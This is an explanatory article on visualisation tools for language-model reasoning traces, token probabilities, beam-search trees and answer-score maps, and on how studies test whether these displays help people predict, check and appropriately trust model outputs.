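# Visualisation tools for tracing language-model reasoning and their effect on human comprehension

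## What a reasoning display shows and how comprehension is tested

A reasoning display is a visual account of how a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, produced an answer. Some displays plot the probabilities that the model assigned to competing words. Others draw a tree of the sentences it might have written, chart how strongly it favoured each possible answer at different points, fold a long written solution into labelled blocks, or colour the words of a question by how strongly they affected the result. Researchers build these displays to debug and audit models, and some design them for people without technical training who want to know whether to believe an answer. It is harder than it looks to establish whether the displays help them decide, because a reader can like a diagram and learn something true from it but still be wrong about the model.

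### How a model writes an answer

A language model reads and writes in tokens, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given all the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. This set of probabilities is the next-token distribution. A simple procedure outside the network then picks one token, either the most probable one or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, and appends it to the text. The model runs again on the lengthened text, and the loop continues until it produces a token that marks the end. For a question *q*, the probability of a whole answer is therefore a product:

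P(x₁, …, xₙ | q) = P(x₁ | q) × P(x₂ | q, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | q, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each token a model generates becomes part of the input for every later token. Ordinary generation has no step for removing a token, so even if the model writes "wait, that is wrong", the earlier text stays in the input and continues to affect what follows.

A model that answers directly has to work out its answer within the few runs of the network that produce the answer's tokens. With a chain of thought, the model first writes out a series of intermediate steps and can use each result as input for what follows. Researchers first got chains of thought by putting worked examples into the question or adding an instruction to think step by step. Developers have since trained reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought without being asked. The text of these steps is called the reasoning trace, and producing it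 takes extra computation every time somebody uses the model.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) compares two responses to a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A system without reasoning immediately answers "sugar cube" and then defends that answer line by line, even arguing that a white cube looks dark once it is in the coffee. A reasoning model works through the clues, considers a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settles on the coffee bean. The reasoning model's trace comes before its answer and so could have influenced it, though not necessarily, whereas the defence of the sugar cube came after the answer and could not have.

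### A wallet for Betty

*ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) presents an interactive tool for viewing reasoning traces and prints the full trace that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 wrote for a question from GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. That question will serve as an example throughout. Betty wants a wallet that costs $100 and has half the money. Her parents give her $15 and her grandparents give twice as much as her parents. How much more does she need?

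The model works out $50, $15 and $30, adds them to get $95, and arrives at $5. Most of the trace is spent rechecking this answer. The model repeats the arithmetic, rereads the phrase "half of the money she needs", then sets up an equation, 50 + 15 + 30 + M = 100, and gets 5 again. It considers whether to count money that Betty has not yet received, concludes that it should, and stops. The answer shown to the user is a solution of a few lines that omits this rechecking.

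Betty's trace is short, but Felder and colleagues cite an average of more than 15,000 tokens on mathematical questions for one small model in the R1 family. Few people will read every line of a trace that long, which is the practical reason for using a display.

### Computation, record, display and reader

A language model's computation consists of an enormous number of multiplications and additions for each token, which nobody can read directly. People can save a record of it, which may be the trace text, the next-token probabilities, or the internal activity, meaning the numbers that pass between the network's layers. A designer makes the display from this record, and a reader forms an understanding from the display.

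Researchers have drawn parts of this distinction under different names. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) separates the reasoning trace from the form in which a user sees it. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) separates the model's process from the narrative that a reader constructs while reading. Together, these distinctions raise three questions about any tool: whether the recorded material matches the model's computation, whether the display matches that material, and whether the reader's understanding matches the display. When the record is read as an explanation, its match with the computation is called faithfulness, meaning the degree to which the explanation reflects what determined the output.

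A display can misrepresent a trace even when the trace itself is intact, and the Betty's wallet problem gives a small example. ReTrace sends the trace to a second language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which groups the lines into phases and writes the labels and summaries. Gemini labelled the passage in which R1 repeats its arithmetic "Correction", a category ReTrace defines as fixing an assumption or a calculation. R1 had made no mistake to fix, but someone who read only the labels could reasonably conclude that it had. Felder and colleagues state that they make no claim about whether the trace matches the model's computation.

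Each kind of display would take something different from the same problem:

| Display | Record behind it | What it could show for the wallet problem |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Next-token distributions | How probable "5" was, against other numbers, at the point where the answer begins |
| Search tree | Several partial texts with their probabilities | One branch that opens with Betty's $50 and another that opens with an equation |
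| Map of answer options | A score for each option after every step | Whether $5 pulls ahead of $20 and $35 as the gifts enter the sum |
| Hierarchy, timeline or graph | Trace text, often with labels from a second model | Blocks for setting up, solving, rechecking and concluding, or an arrow from the parents' $15 to the grandparents' $30 |
| Heatmap with a written account | Saliency scores and a generated sentence | Strong colour on "half" and "twice", and a sentence on why those words matter |

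Felder and colleagues published the labelled blocks. The other rows describe what a designer could draw. The rival options in the map come from mistakes: $20 from assuming the grandparents give only as much as the parents, and $35 from leaving their gift out. A saliency score, in the last row, estimates how much a piece of the input affected the output, and a heatmap shows such scores as colour intensity.

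The rows give different information. Blocks built from the trace don't show how close the model came to writing another number, and probabilities at the answer position don't show that the model checked its work in several ways. Recent tools for traces far longer than Betty's mostly belong in the fourth row. *ReasoningLens* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) arranges the text in a hierarchy that separates high-level strategy from detailed execution, while the system in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) links the steps with arcs and arrows so that a user can follow an error back to its source. Both work from the trace, so any difference between the trace and the model's computation carries over into what they display.

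### The problem, the trace and the model

Suppose a reader closes the wallet display feeling that it all makes sense. That feeling could refer to quite different things.

A reader may understand the problem, the trace or the model. Understanding the problem means knowing that Betty is $5 short and being able to redo the sum, which requires neither a model nor a display. Understanding the trace means knowing that R1 reached the answer early, spent most of its text rechecking, tried an equation as an alternative and never changed its answer. A reader who understands the model could say how it would respond if the question also mentioned a cousin who gives $10 to Betty's brother, or which words in the question and which lines of the trace the answer actually depended on.

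A reader can have one of these without the others. Someone with weak arithmetic can accurately describe the steps in the trace. An engineer who has seen thousands of R1's answers may predict its mistakes well without opening this trace. A good maths teacher who reads the trace closely may understand the problem and the text perfectly but form a false belief about the model, because she fills the gaps with what a pupil would have been doing. Most disputes over whether a display "improves understanding" depend on which of these the experimenter measured.

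### Predicting what the model will do

The most direct test of whether people understand a model is to ask them to predict its output. How well they can do this with the help of an explanation is called simulatability. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, described two versions of the test. In forward simulation, a person gets an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, the person also gets the output and must say what would have to change for the model to produce a different one. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, made the second task easier to score by editing the input themselves and asking people to predict the new output.

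The problem about Betty's wallet shows how easily such a test can go wrong. Suppose the price is raised to $120 and people are asked to predict the model's answer. Betty has half the price, $60, and the gifts bring her to $105, so she needs $15 more. Anyone who can do this sum will predict $15 and will very probably be right, because the model can do it too. They could score very well without using the display, so the score would not measure whether the display helped them.

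Hase and Bansal designed their experiment to prevent this sort of leak. They measured people's predictions before and after the explanations, with the same examples visible both times, so that the benefit of practice with examples would not be mistaken for a benefit of explanation. In the forward test, they used different cases from the ones they had explained, since some explanations nearly reveal the output. They balanced cases the model got right against cases it got wrong, so that knowing the true answer would not be enough to predict the model's output. They also required a prediction for every case, so that an explanation that applies to only a few cases would not seem better than it was.

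Balancing correct and wrong outputs does not fully prevent participants from scoring well without understanding the model. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) replaced human participants with language models, which predicted the outputs of text classifiers. Half of those outputs were correct and half were wrong, so a participant that always gave the true label would score 0.5. The language models scored above 0.7 on several datasets when given only a task description and the category names, without any explanation or example of the classifier's behaviour. To reach 0.7, they must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's errors, presumably because they solved the task themselves and made the same mistakes on hard cases. Poché and colleagues tested no people, but a person who misread the same sentences as the classifier would also score higher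 without understanding it. Replacing the category names with labels such as "Class_1" created another problem, because the best-scoring "explanation" then merely revealed which category each label stood for.

People also bring their own knowledge to a prediction. One of the explanations in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) gives the human lifespan as about 80 years and concludes that a monkey would not outlive a human. What the model would say about some other animal depends on facts that the explanation leaves out, and two annotators may fill them in differently. The remedy was to ask annotators only whether the explanation logically implies an answer to the follow-up question, and to set aside the follow-ups for which it implies none. Simulation precision is then

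precision = follow-ups where the implied answer matches the model's actual answer ÷ follow-ups for which the explanation implies an answer

This makes the score more consistent between annotators but excludes every case where the explanation doesn't help. Under any of these designs, a good prediction score is evidence that a person can anticipate the model's outputs, but not that they understand why the model produces them.

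### Finding mistakes and knowing when to trust

Prediction is a slightly artificial task, since most users need to catch errors. Error detection means noticing that a trace contains a mistake, and error localisation means identifying the step where it occurs. To test both on the wallet trace, an experimenter could change one line so that twice $15 becomes $45 and see who finds the mistake. Lim and colleagues did this with traces from OpenAI's GPT-5, placing exactly one intended error in each altered trace. Participants chose a step, "No error", or "I cannot determine", and those who chose a step then said what type of error it was.

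The test also needs correct traces, because a participant who distrusts everything would detect every error and could be identified only by false alarms, which are reports of an error in a correct trace. With both detections and false alarms counted, this is probably the most useful test for the everyday purpose of checking answers, but it provides little information about the model. A person finds the false $45 by knowing arithmetic and reading carefully, and a wrong line may or may not have played any part in the model's answer. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to spot than natural ones, and Lim and colleagues accept that their results could depend on the type and location of the errors they chose.

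Trust calibration means accepting the model's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Accepting a wrong output is over-trust. A high rate of correct decisions is weak evidence of calibration, because someone who accepts everything from a model that is right nine times in ten will decide correctly 90% of the time. Decisions about right and wrong outputs therefore need separate scores. The outputs also need to be hard enough to judge. Felder and colleagues asked participants whether R1's answers were correct, and nearly everyone judged them correctly with or without a diagram because the questions were easy. Lim and colleagues asked participants to rate from 1 to 5, among other things, how far they would rely on the reasoning and whether they would verify it first. These ratings measure inclination to trust, and they are evidence of calibration only if some outputs are wrong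 and the ratings are compared with whether each output was correct.

### Asking about the trace, and asking how it felt

Comprehension questions are the most familiar kind of test. Felder and colleagues asked participants nine questions in each trial. Among other things, participants had to summarise the model's strategy, find the step at which it became confident, name any methods of verification, estimate what share of the reasoning went into verification, and point out redundant steps. Two researchers who did not know which display a participant had used graded the summaries from 0 to 2. Such questions measure whether someone has understood the trace, but participants can also do better with a display simply because it shows an answer. The visual versions of ReTrace showed the share of steps in each phase, so participants could estimate the share of verification partly by reading off a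 number.

Some questions about a trace have no agreed answer. Lim and colleagues asked participants which step led most directly to the final answer. They found correctness too hard to define, so they reported how much participants agreed. Agreement is informative, but participants can all agree on the wrong step.

Levy and colleagues used the model itself to determine the correct answers. They deleted one sentence from a trace, let the model continue from the shortened text, and checked whether the meaning of a later sentence changed. If it did, the later sentence depended on the deleted one. In one item, about a man who runs 60-metre sprints, participants had to find the sentence that "Each sprint is 60 meters" depended on. The correct choice is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because the model wrote something else when that remark was deleted. Readers will be tempted to choose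 an earlier line that restates the 60 metres. Answering correctly requires predicting the model's behaviour, although the question looks like one about the text. Participants were correct 29% of the time, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing. The method can also miss dependencies. The original question gives the sprint length too, so the model could still use it after the restatement was deleted. A deletion test will count such a line as irrelevant even if the model had been drawing on it.

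Self-report is the easiest measure to collect. Participants say how easy the task felt, how confident they are and which display they prefer. This is the right way to find out whether people would choose to use a tool, but it has a poor record as a substitute for the other tests. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict a model's answers with and without its explanations. With explanations, average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, while accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. Hase and Bansal likewise found that people's ratings of explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped.

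Because experiments with people are slow and expensive, many researchers now have a language model make the predictions instead. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) used GPT-5-mini as the reader and found that smoother wording did not reliably make an explanation more useful. This method can be a sensible way to screen a large number of explanations, but it is a doubtful guide to human comprehension. In Hong and Roth's experiment, the language-model judge's yes-or-no predictions matched those of the human participants only about 60% of the time, while random guessing would have matched them half the time.

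## Showing next-token probabilities and search trees

Next-token probabilities are closer to the model's computation than any other record a designer can draw on, because the procedure that picks each token uses them directly. A display of these probabilities therefore shows numbers that shaped the text, whereas the steps in a reasoning trace may not have shaped it. However, the designer has to choose a handful of numbers out of many thousands, and readers can easily mistake the probability of a particular wording for the probability that a claim is true.

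### From scores to probabilities

The last layer of the network outputs one score for every token in the vocabulary. Engineers call these scores logits, and they can take any value, positive or negative. A function named softmax turns them into probabilities:

P(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, a setting outside the network. The exponential makes every value positive, and dividing by the sum makes them add up to 1.

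Readers of a next-token probability display need to know the temperature, because the same logits can produce a lopsided bar chart or a fairly even one. For example, if a vocabulary has three tokens with logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at a temperature of 1 are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the top token's probability to 0.87, while raising the temperature to 2 reduces that probability to 0.51. The order of the tokens stays the same at every temperature.

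Software usually takes the logarithm of a text's probability, which turns the product of token probabilities into a sum:

log P(x₁, …, xₙ | q) = Σₜ log P(xₜ | q, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

A token with probability 1 adds nothing to this sum of log probabilities, or logprobs, and a less probable token adds a negative amount. Adding logprobs avoids the numbers that multiplying probabilities can produce, which may be too small for a computer to store accurately. Even a hundred tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a joint probability of only about 0.00003. The probability of a whole answer is also hard to interpret, because a long answer has a tiny probability even if the model had no serious alternative at any step.

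### How beam search builds a tree

Taking the most probable token each time, which programmers call greedy search, can miss the most probable text. Suppose a model can begin an answer with token A or token B:

| First token | Its probability | Probability of its best continuation | Probability of the pair | Log-probability of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.18 | −1.71 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 | −1.02 |

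Greedy search takes A and ends up with a pair half as probable as the one that starts with B. Beam search delays the choice by keeping several partial texts, and the number it keeps, *k*, is the beam width:

1. Compute the next-token distribution for the question and keep the *k* most probable first tokens.
2. Extend each partial text with every token in the vocabulary, adding the new token's log-probability to the running total.
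3. Keep the *k* highest totals in the whole pool, whichever partial text they grew from, and drop the rest.
4. Repeat until the surviving texts have ended, then output the one with the highest total.

With a width of two, the search keeps both A and B after the first step and finds the pair with probability 0.36. With a width of one, the procedure is greedy search. A wider beam takes more computation and still may not find the most probable text, because a text with an improbable start can be dropped before the search reaches its highly probable continuation.

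The texts that the search keeps and those it abandons share their beginnings, so a designer can draw them as a tree. *Seq2Seq-Vis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2018) did this for translation models and used a tree to help explain an error. A model translated a German sentence about journeys that begin when it gets dark in the streets as "The longest journey begins, when it gets to the streets", omitting "dark". The list of likely next words showed that the model had given "dark" almost the same probability as "to", but the beam was too narrow to keep "dark", so it was missing from the search tree. When the user clicked on "dark" to force the search to include it, the model produced the correct translation. The fault lay mostly in the search procedure, and the tree alone would not have shown the missing word.

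### Reading and editing a tree in generAItor

Spinner, Kehlbeck and colleagues (2024) built *generAItor*, a workspace centred on the beam search tree, for linguists who study model behaviour and for curious people with no background in language models. The tree runs from left to right, starting with the user's prompt. Each edge shows the probability of the next node given the text before it, both as a number and by the edge's thickness. The label "Head" marks the end of the most probable branch, which becomes the output unless the user chooses another. Branches dropped during the search remain visible as stubs, and dotted edges mark places where the text has begun to loop.

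The colours show meaning and sentiment, not probability. Keywords take their colour from a two-dimensional map that places words with similar meanings close together. Edges turn red or green according to the sentiment of the text so far, as scored by a separate classifier trained on social media posts. A red branch means only that the classifier rated the wording as negative, but readers could easily mistake it for a sign that the model was unsure.

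A user can rewrite a node, delete it along with everything that follows, or start a new search from it. Spinner and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary journalist who uses GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to write about the United States. The most probable branch repeats itself ("a nation of immigrants, of immigrants, of immigrants"), so he picks the second most probable, in which the immigrants come "from all over the globe". Later the model produces a population of 1.5 million. He types in 331 million and a figure for economic output, and the model's continuation describes America as the largest economy in the world. After an edit, the user's words are part of the input, so the tree shows how the model continues them rather than what it would have written alone.

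Another button, "re-train to here", adjusts the model so that the chosen branch becomes more probable. In one test by Spinner and colleagues, four training steps on a sentence ending in "deaf" raised that word's probability from 0.000012 to 0.32. Writers may find this convenient, but people trying to understand a model should be careful with it, because every tree drawn afterwards comes from a slightly different model.

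The workspace can also draw trees for several versions of a prompt side by side. GPT-2 continued the prompt "After receiving their degree, John wants to become" with "a lawyer", but when Jessica replaced John, it continued with "a nurse". This small experiment supports a firmer conclusion than a single tree would, because only the name changed.

Spinner and colleagues tested the workspace with ten people. Six non-experts repeated the journalist's task with GPT-2 in sessions of 15 to 25 minutes, working alongside a researcher. Four computational linguists explored how two versions of RedPajama, a 3-billion-parameter model, handled negation and whether their outputs were biased. Everyone found the workspace easy to use. The tree helped the non-experts spot repetitive text quickly, but they disliked the amount of manual work, and one felt that the model was working against him. Two of the linguists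 explored eagerly, while the other two needed guidance.

Those results concern usability. No participants worked without the tree for comparison, and none had to predict an output or find a factual error, so the study doesn't show whether they understood the model any better afterwards. The most informative response was probably from one of the linguists, who objected that the tree misleads when the distribution is flat. If the three most probable tokens have probabilities of 0.04, 0.03 and 0.03, a tree of width three shows them as the model's options and leaves out 90% of the distribution. The linguist suggested showing the top 500 tokens on request. This objection is hard to reconcile with Spinner and colleagues' claim that the tree "neither neglects important information nor induces false rationalization". They are right that the tree represents the search directly, but the search itself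 discards most of the distribution when it is flat.

### Using the tree to examine prompts

*Revealing the Unwritten* (Spinner, Kehlbeck and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study, applied the same workspace to five known problems with prompts: sensitivity to small changes, negation, quantifiers such as "all" and "some", social bias, and competition between different wordings of an answer. The researchers first examined how much of interest a user misses by seeing only the final text. They ranked the branches by the order in which the search had dropped them, then counted words related to the prompt's subject, such as country names for a prompt about the world economy. In one setting, the main branch contained 27 such words, the branches of rank one 41 and those of rank two 30.

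The comparison somewhat favours the runner-up branches, because a tree has only one main branch but can have a new rank-one branch at every fork, so the 41 words come from a larger pool. A sentence that names a country also isn't necessarily true or useful. Still, the count shows that there are on-topic alternatives just outside the text that people normally see. Branches beyond rank three contained almost none, so Spinner and colleagues concluded that a beam wider than four is rarely worth examining.

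In the negation example, RedPajama was asked which red berries grow on small green bushes, and "raspberries" was not among its top three answers. When the prompt also said "Do not use the word 'raspberries'", "raspberries" became the most probable answer. The final text alone would show that the model disobeyed the instruction, but comparing the two trees also shows that the instruction made the forbidden word more probable. In another case, adding a single space to the end of a question about India's economic output replaced a reasonable answer with an endless run of line breaks. The text alone would not reveal the likely cause, which is that the model's vocabulary has a token combining the dollar sign with the space before it, and this token no longer fits after a separate space.

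Competition between wordings affects almost every display of answer probabilities. A language model spreads its probability over strings of tokens, and several strings can express the same answer. Suppose a model answers the problem about Betty's wallet with these probabilities:

| Text of the answer | Probability | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "$20" | 0.30 | $20 |
| "$5" | 0.28 | $5 |
| "5 dollars" | 0.24 | $5 |
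| "five more dollars" | 0.18 | $5 |

The correct answer, $5, has a total probability of 0.70, but the most probable single wording gives the wrong answer, $20. Beam search would output "$20", and a tree would put its Head there. Someone reading the tree could conclude that the model is more likely to answer $20, when it would answer $5 in seven out of ten random draws. Adding up the probabilities of each answer's wordings would fix this, but someone would have to decide which strings mean the same thing, and the tree contains only some of those strings.

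Spinner and colleagues looked for this effect with a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The sensible choice among the options in the prompt was "Whirlpool bath", but GPT-2 gave the highest probability to "Coffee cup" and RedPajama to "Cup". This matched an earlier report, but it does not by itself prove that competing wordings caused the error, since the models may have been poor at the question. A second example from the same report did not replicate, as both models correctly rated "U.S. of A." above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America.

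### When the model samples

A beam search tree shows exactly how a text was generated only if beam search produced it. Present-day assistants often draw each token at random from the distribution instead, so Spinner and colleagues' description of beam search as the most common way to generate text from a language model fits translation systems better. The temperature setting in many commercial interfaces is for this kind of random sampling, as is top-p, which restricts the draw to the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total.

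In the small example with A and B, sampling at a temperature of 1 produces the pair with probability 0.36 in about 36 runs out of 100, the pair with probability 0.18 in about 18, and something else in the other 46. A beam search tree of width two would mark the first pair as the output, although most users would receive a different text. To find high-probability continuations, a designer can still run beam search on a model that normally samples, but the tree then has to be labelled as showing possible texts. To show what happened in a particular conversation, the display needs the tokens the model sampled and their probabilities at the time.

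### Colouring tokens by probability

The simplest way to display that record is to colour each token in the text. OpenAI's playground, a web page where developers could try its models, had an option to highlight tokens with especially high or low probability. Colouring takes up no extra room and works for texts far too long to show as a tree.

It also hides the alternatives. Imagine two tokens that both had a probability of 0.5. One of them had a single rival, also at 0.5, and the other had fifty rivals at 0.01 each. Both tokens get the same colour, but in the first case the model was split between two options and in the second it had a clear favourite. A designer can colour by uncertainty instead, using the entropy of the whole distribution:

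H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Entropy distinguishes the two cases, at 1 bit for the first and about 3.8 bits for the second. However, it is higher for the case with the clear favourite, which may surprise a reader who expects "uncertain" to mean "close to a tie". Neither measure accounts for what the tokens mean.

*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such highlights help people find mistakes. The researchers gave three short Python tasks to each of 30 programmers from a large American technology company. OpenAI's Codex model had already written a faulty solution to each task, and the programmers had ten minutes per task to repair it. Each programmer did one task with no highlights, one with highlights on the tokens to which Codex had given a low probability, and one with highlights on the tokens that other programmers were likely to change.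 The researchers randomised the task order and which display went with each task.

Vasconcelos and colleagues identified the likely edits by asking earlier volunteers to correct the same three programs, with six people for each program. They highlighted every token that at least four of the six had changed. For the other display, they set the probability threshold at 0.694, which made the amount of highlighted text nearly equal, at 205 characters against 203.

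| Average result | No highlights | Low-probability tokens | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per task, capped at 10 | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Share of the program's tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Highlighted tokens left unchanged | – | 74% | 35% |
| The same tokens left unchanged when not highlighted | – | 77% | 54% |
| Usefulness of the highlights, from 1 to 7 | – | 2.9 | 3.9 |

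Highlighting by probability gave no measurable benefit over plain text. Participants finished significantly faster when likely edits were highlighted than when low-probability tokens were, but the advantage over plain text was only marginally significant (p = 0.066). The ten-minute limit probably made these differences look smaller, because 70% of participants ran out of time in each of the two slower conditions, compared with 44% when likely edits were highlighted. The differences in test results look large but were not statistically significant with so few participants.

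Programmers left 77% of the low-probability tokens unchanged without highlighting and 74% with it, so the highlighting hardly affected what they did. One participant said there were so many highlights that he ignored them. Highlighting the tokens likely to be edited changed behaviour much more, although people would have altered many of those tokens anyway.

The highlighted code shows why probability did so poorly. Codex gave low probabilities to the word that opens a function, to "if" and "return", to comparison signs and to the names of new variables. Code can correctly continue in many ways at these points, so the probability is divided among many valid options. In one task, Codex used a keyword that does not exist in Python, failed to capitalise "True" and "False", and gave the function the wrong name, but the probability display highlighted none of these errors. It did highlight one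 real error in another task. The paper also cites earlier evidence that generation probabilities help to predict which code suggestions programmers accept, so they have some use even though they don't reliably locate errors.

The experiment supports error highlighting in general less strongly than it may appear to. The likely edits came from people who had repaired the same programs, which a real tool could not arrange for new code, so the result shows roughly what good highlights could achieve. The threshold for low probability was also odd, because the display would have marked a token with a probability of 0.65 as uncertain even though it was more probable than all its alternatives combined. Vasconcelos and colleagues had a sound reason for this threshold, since they needed equal amounts of highlighting, but a stricter threshold might have produced less noise.

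Even the better highlights carried a risk. One program added an unwanted zero to every result, and the likely-edits display marked only that zero. Deleting it passed all the tests provided but left the program wrong for one unusual input. Three of the nine people with this display submitted that faulty version, as did three of ten with the probability display and two of eleven with no display. Those with the likely edits submitted it after 6.8 minutes on average, compared with 9.1 minutes for the probability group and 7.5 for those with no display. With so few people, this is only a hint of over-trust, but it is plausible that people who see a highlight in one place assume the rest is fine.

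Afterwards, the researchers showed participants other designs. Most preferred shading to exact percentages, and they had little use for a single score for the whole program. One said that 90% and 80% didn't feel very different. Several wanted to know why a token was uncertain and what to do about it, which a probability cannot show.

### Probabilities after a long trace

Token probabilities are also harder to interpret in reasoning models, because the trace is part of the input when the model writes its answer. DeepSeek-R1 had written several times that Betty needs $5 before it gave its final answer, so it probably assigned the "5" in that answer a probability close to 1. That probability would mostly reflect how closely the answer follows the trace. If the model had miscalculated twice $15 as $45 in the trace and concluded that Betty already had enough money, that conclusion could have been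 just as probable in the answer. To see where the result was still open, a designer has to look earlier in the trace or score the possible answers at several points in it.

Outsiders can no longer get next-token probabilities for many commercial models. OpenAI's current guide, *Using GPT-6*, instructs developers to remove any request for log-probabilities unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". That setting is available for GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not for GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. Developers reported a similar restriction in the GPT-5 series in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, where they quoted an error message to the effect that reasoning models do not support log-probabilities.

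Google began offering token probabilities for its Gemini models, then removed them from newer versions. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, announced log-probabilities for Gemini models on Vertex AI, Google's cloud service, and wrote that the model's reasoning was "no longer a black box". That claim was too strong, because the feature returned the probability of each chosen token and its main alternatives, which shows what else the model might have written but not why it favoured one token. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum why the log-probabilities had disappeared and was told that the 3.X models intentionally no longer return them. J_Kvt could still get them from Gemini 2.5 Flash, but a developer in another thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, reported that they had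 stopped for version 2.5 as well.

In 2024, Spinner and colleagues could still expect to build their tree for GPT-4 from the log-probabilities that OpenAI supplied. Doing the same for GPT-6.1 Terra requires switching off its reasoning, so the tree shows how the model answers directly, which may differ from how it answers after a long trace. To get the probabilities inside a trace, researchers can run models with public weights, such as DeepSeek-R1, on their own machines.

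## Showing how answer options score as the reasoning proceeds

A researcher who can run a model locally can stop its reasoning trace after any sentence and compute the probability the model assigns to each possible answer as the next text. Repeating this after every sentence shows when one answer became more probable than the others. *Landscape of Thoughts* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) turns these scores into maps for multiple-choice questions. The scores come directly from the model's probabilities, but they go through several transformations before they appear on the map.

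### From sentences to a map

The method first cuts a trace into sentences, t₁ to tₙ, which Zhou and colleagues call thoughts. State sᵢ is the question followed by the first *i* sentences. The model that wrote the trace then computes the probability of each answer option cⱼ given that state, and a formula turns the probability into a distance:

d(sᵢ, cⱼ) = P(cⱼ | sᵢ)^(−1/|cⱼ|)

Here |cⱼ| is the number of tokens in the option. This quantity is the option's perplexity. It equals 1 if the model is certain of every token and 2 if each token has, on average, the probability of a coin toss. Taking the average per token keeps a long option from scoring badly just because it is long. The method then divides each distance by the sum over all *k* options:

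fᵢ = [d(sᵢ, c₁), …, d(sᵢ, cₖ)] ÷ Σⱼ d(sᵢ, cⱼ)

Suppose Betty's wallet problem came with the options $5, $20 and $35, and the model scored them partway through its trace as follows:

| Option | Mean log-probability per token | Perplexity | Share of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | −0.5 | 1.65 | 0.133 |
| $20 | −1.2 | 3.32 | 0.269 |
| $35 | −2.0 | 7.39 | 0.598 |

The perplexities add up to 12.36, so the feature vector for this state is (0.133, 0.269, 0.598). The smallest number belongs to the option the model favours most. A reader who mistook these numbers for probabilities would think the model favoured $35, which is the answer it favours least.

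The options also need positions on the map. Zhou and colleagues give option *j* a landmark with 0 in its own place and 1/k everywhere else:

cⱼ = (1/k) × [1(j ≠ 1), …, 1(j ≠ k)]

The term 1(j ≠ 1) equals 1 when *j* is not 1, and 0 otherwise. The landmark for $5 is therefore (0, 1/3, 1/3). The state in the example is 0.30 from that landmark, 0.43 from the one for $20 and 0.63 from the one for $35. With these definitions, the nearest landmark is always that of the favoured option, though this may not hold once the method flattens the space.

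A single map pools ten traces for each of 50 questions. To make this possible, Zhou and colleagues reorder the options so that the correct one always comes first. The landmark for the correct answer then means the same thing throughout, but the landmark for the third option stands for an unrelated mistake in every question. An algorithm called t-SNE assigns each state a position in two dimensions, and a smoothing formula turns the dots into shaded regions:

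p(v) = (1/rn) × Σₛ exp(−‖v − s‖² / 2σ²)

The sum runs over the states of *r* traces with *n* states each, *v* is a position on the map, and σ sets how far each point spreads. Traces that end in the right answer appear in blue and the others in red, with a separate panel for each fifth of the reasoning. In the interactive version of *Landscape of Thoughts*, hovering over a point shows its text.

### What the maps showed about models

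Zhou and colleagues mapped the reasoning traces of four of Meta's open-weight Llama models, ranging from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. On AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, accuracy rose from 15.8% for the smallest model to 84.4% for the largest, and the larger models' traces clustered more tightly around the correct answer. For any one model, wrong traces seemed to converge on an answer after 20–40% of the steps, while correct traces did so only in the last fifth.

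Two statistics were meant to confirm what the eye sees. For the convergence coefficient, Zhou and colleagues fit log dᵢ ≈ α + βi to the distance between each state and the end of the trace, and report e^β. A value below 1 means that the distance shrinks with each step. What they call speed is the straight-line distance from start to finish on the map, divided by the length of the path travelled. The table gives both for four ways of prompting or searching, alongside the 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AQuA:

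| Method | Coefficient, right traces | Coefficient, wrong traces | Speed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 1.026 | 0.975 | 0.322 | 84.4% |
| Least-to-most (easier subproblems first) | 1.026 | 0.989 | 0.224 | 82.2% |
| Tree of Thoughts | 1.004 | 0.987 | 0.205 | 81.6% |
| Monte Carlo tree search (repeated trial branches) | 1.002 | 0.985 | 0.198 | 75.8% |

The wrong traces move closer to their endpoint, and with a coefficient of 0.975 the distance falls by about a quarter over twelve steps. The right traces drift slightly away, although the maps suggest that they converge slowly. Their coefficient is 1.026, so the distance grows by more than a third. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this "slight divergence". A late jump to the answer could reconcile the divergence with the maps, but a single slope can't show such a jump. The paper also defines the distance inconsistently,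 in some places to the trace's own last state and in others to the correct answer, which makes the coefficient hard to interpret.

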